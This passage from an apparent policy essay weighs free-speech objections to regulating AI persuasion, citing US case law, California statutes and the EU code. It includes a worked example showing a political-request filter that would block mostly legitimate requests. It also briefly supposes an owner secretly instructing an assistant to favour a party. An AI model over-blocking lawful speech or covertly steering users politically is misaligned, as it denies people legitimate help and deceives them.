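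A broader threshold can include these cases, but someone then has to decide what counts as manipulation, which is the main free-speech objection to regulating persuasion. Most political speech tries to change beliefs on a large scale, and much of it presents facts selectively. An official who could order companies to block "distortion" might start with foreign bots and later block the opposition's leaflets. China already sets political rules for AI services. A law meant to prevent lock-in could therefore give a government the control over information that lock-in requires.

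American courts have taken this objection seriously. The First Amendment protects many false statements, and since 1969 the government has been able to punish people for advocating violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawbreaking and are likely to succeed. In 2024 California restricted deceptive AI-made election material. A satirist who had made a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and a federal judge blocked most of the law within weeks. Cases like this give lawmakers a practical reason to focus on weapons and cyberattacks.

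The objection applies less to the EU code, which makes developers assess their models but does not forbid anyone to speak. However, a cautious developer may block lawful speech to avoid trouble. Suppose an AI assistant gets a million political requests a day, of which 1,000 are attempts at manipulation. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would stop 900 attempts at manipulation and about 20,000 legitimate requests, so about 96% of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Limits on using AI for political campaigns have a similar drawback, since an honest candidate with little money would probably obey them while a foreign propagandist switched to a model without safeguards.

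Some rules don't require anyone to judge whether a message is true. Since 2019, California has banned people from using bots to influence a vote if they hide that the speaker is a bot in order to deceive voters. A similar rule could require companies to publish their assistants' hidden instructions, so that outsiders could see if an owner had told one to favour a party. Such rules threaten free speech less because they apply regardless of the speaker's opinion. They would help most in countries with independent courts and journalists, but a government that already controlled both could ignore them.
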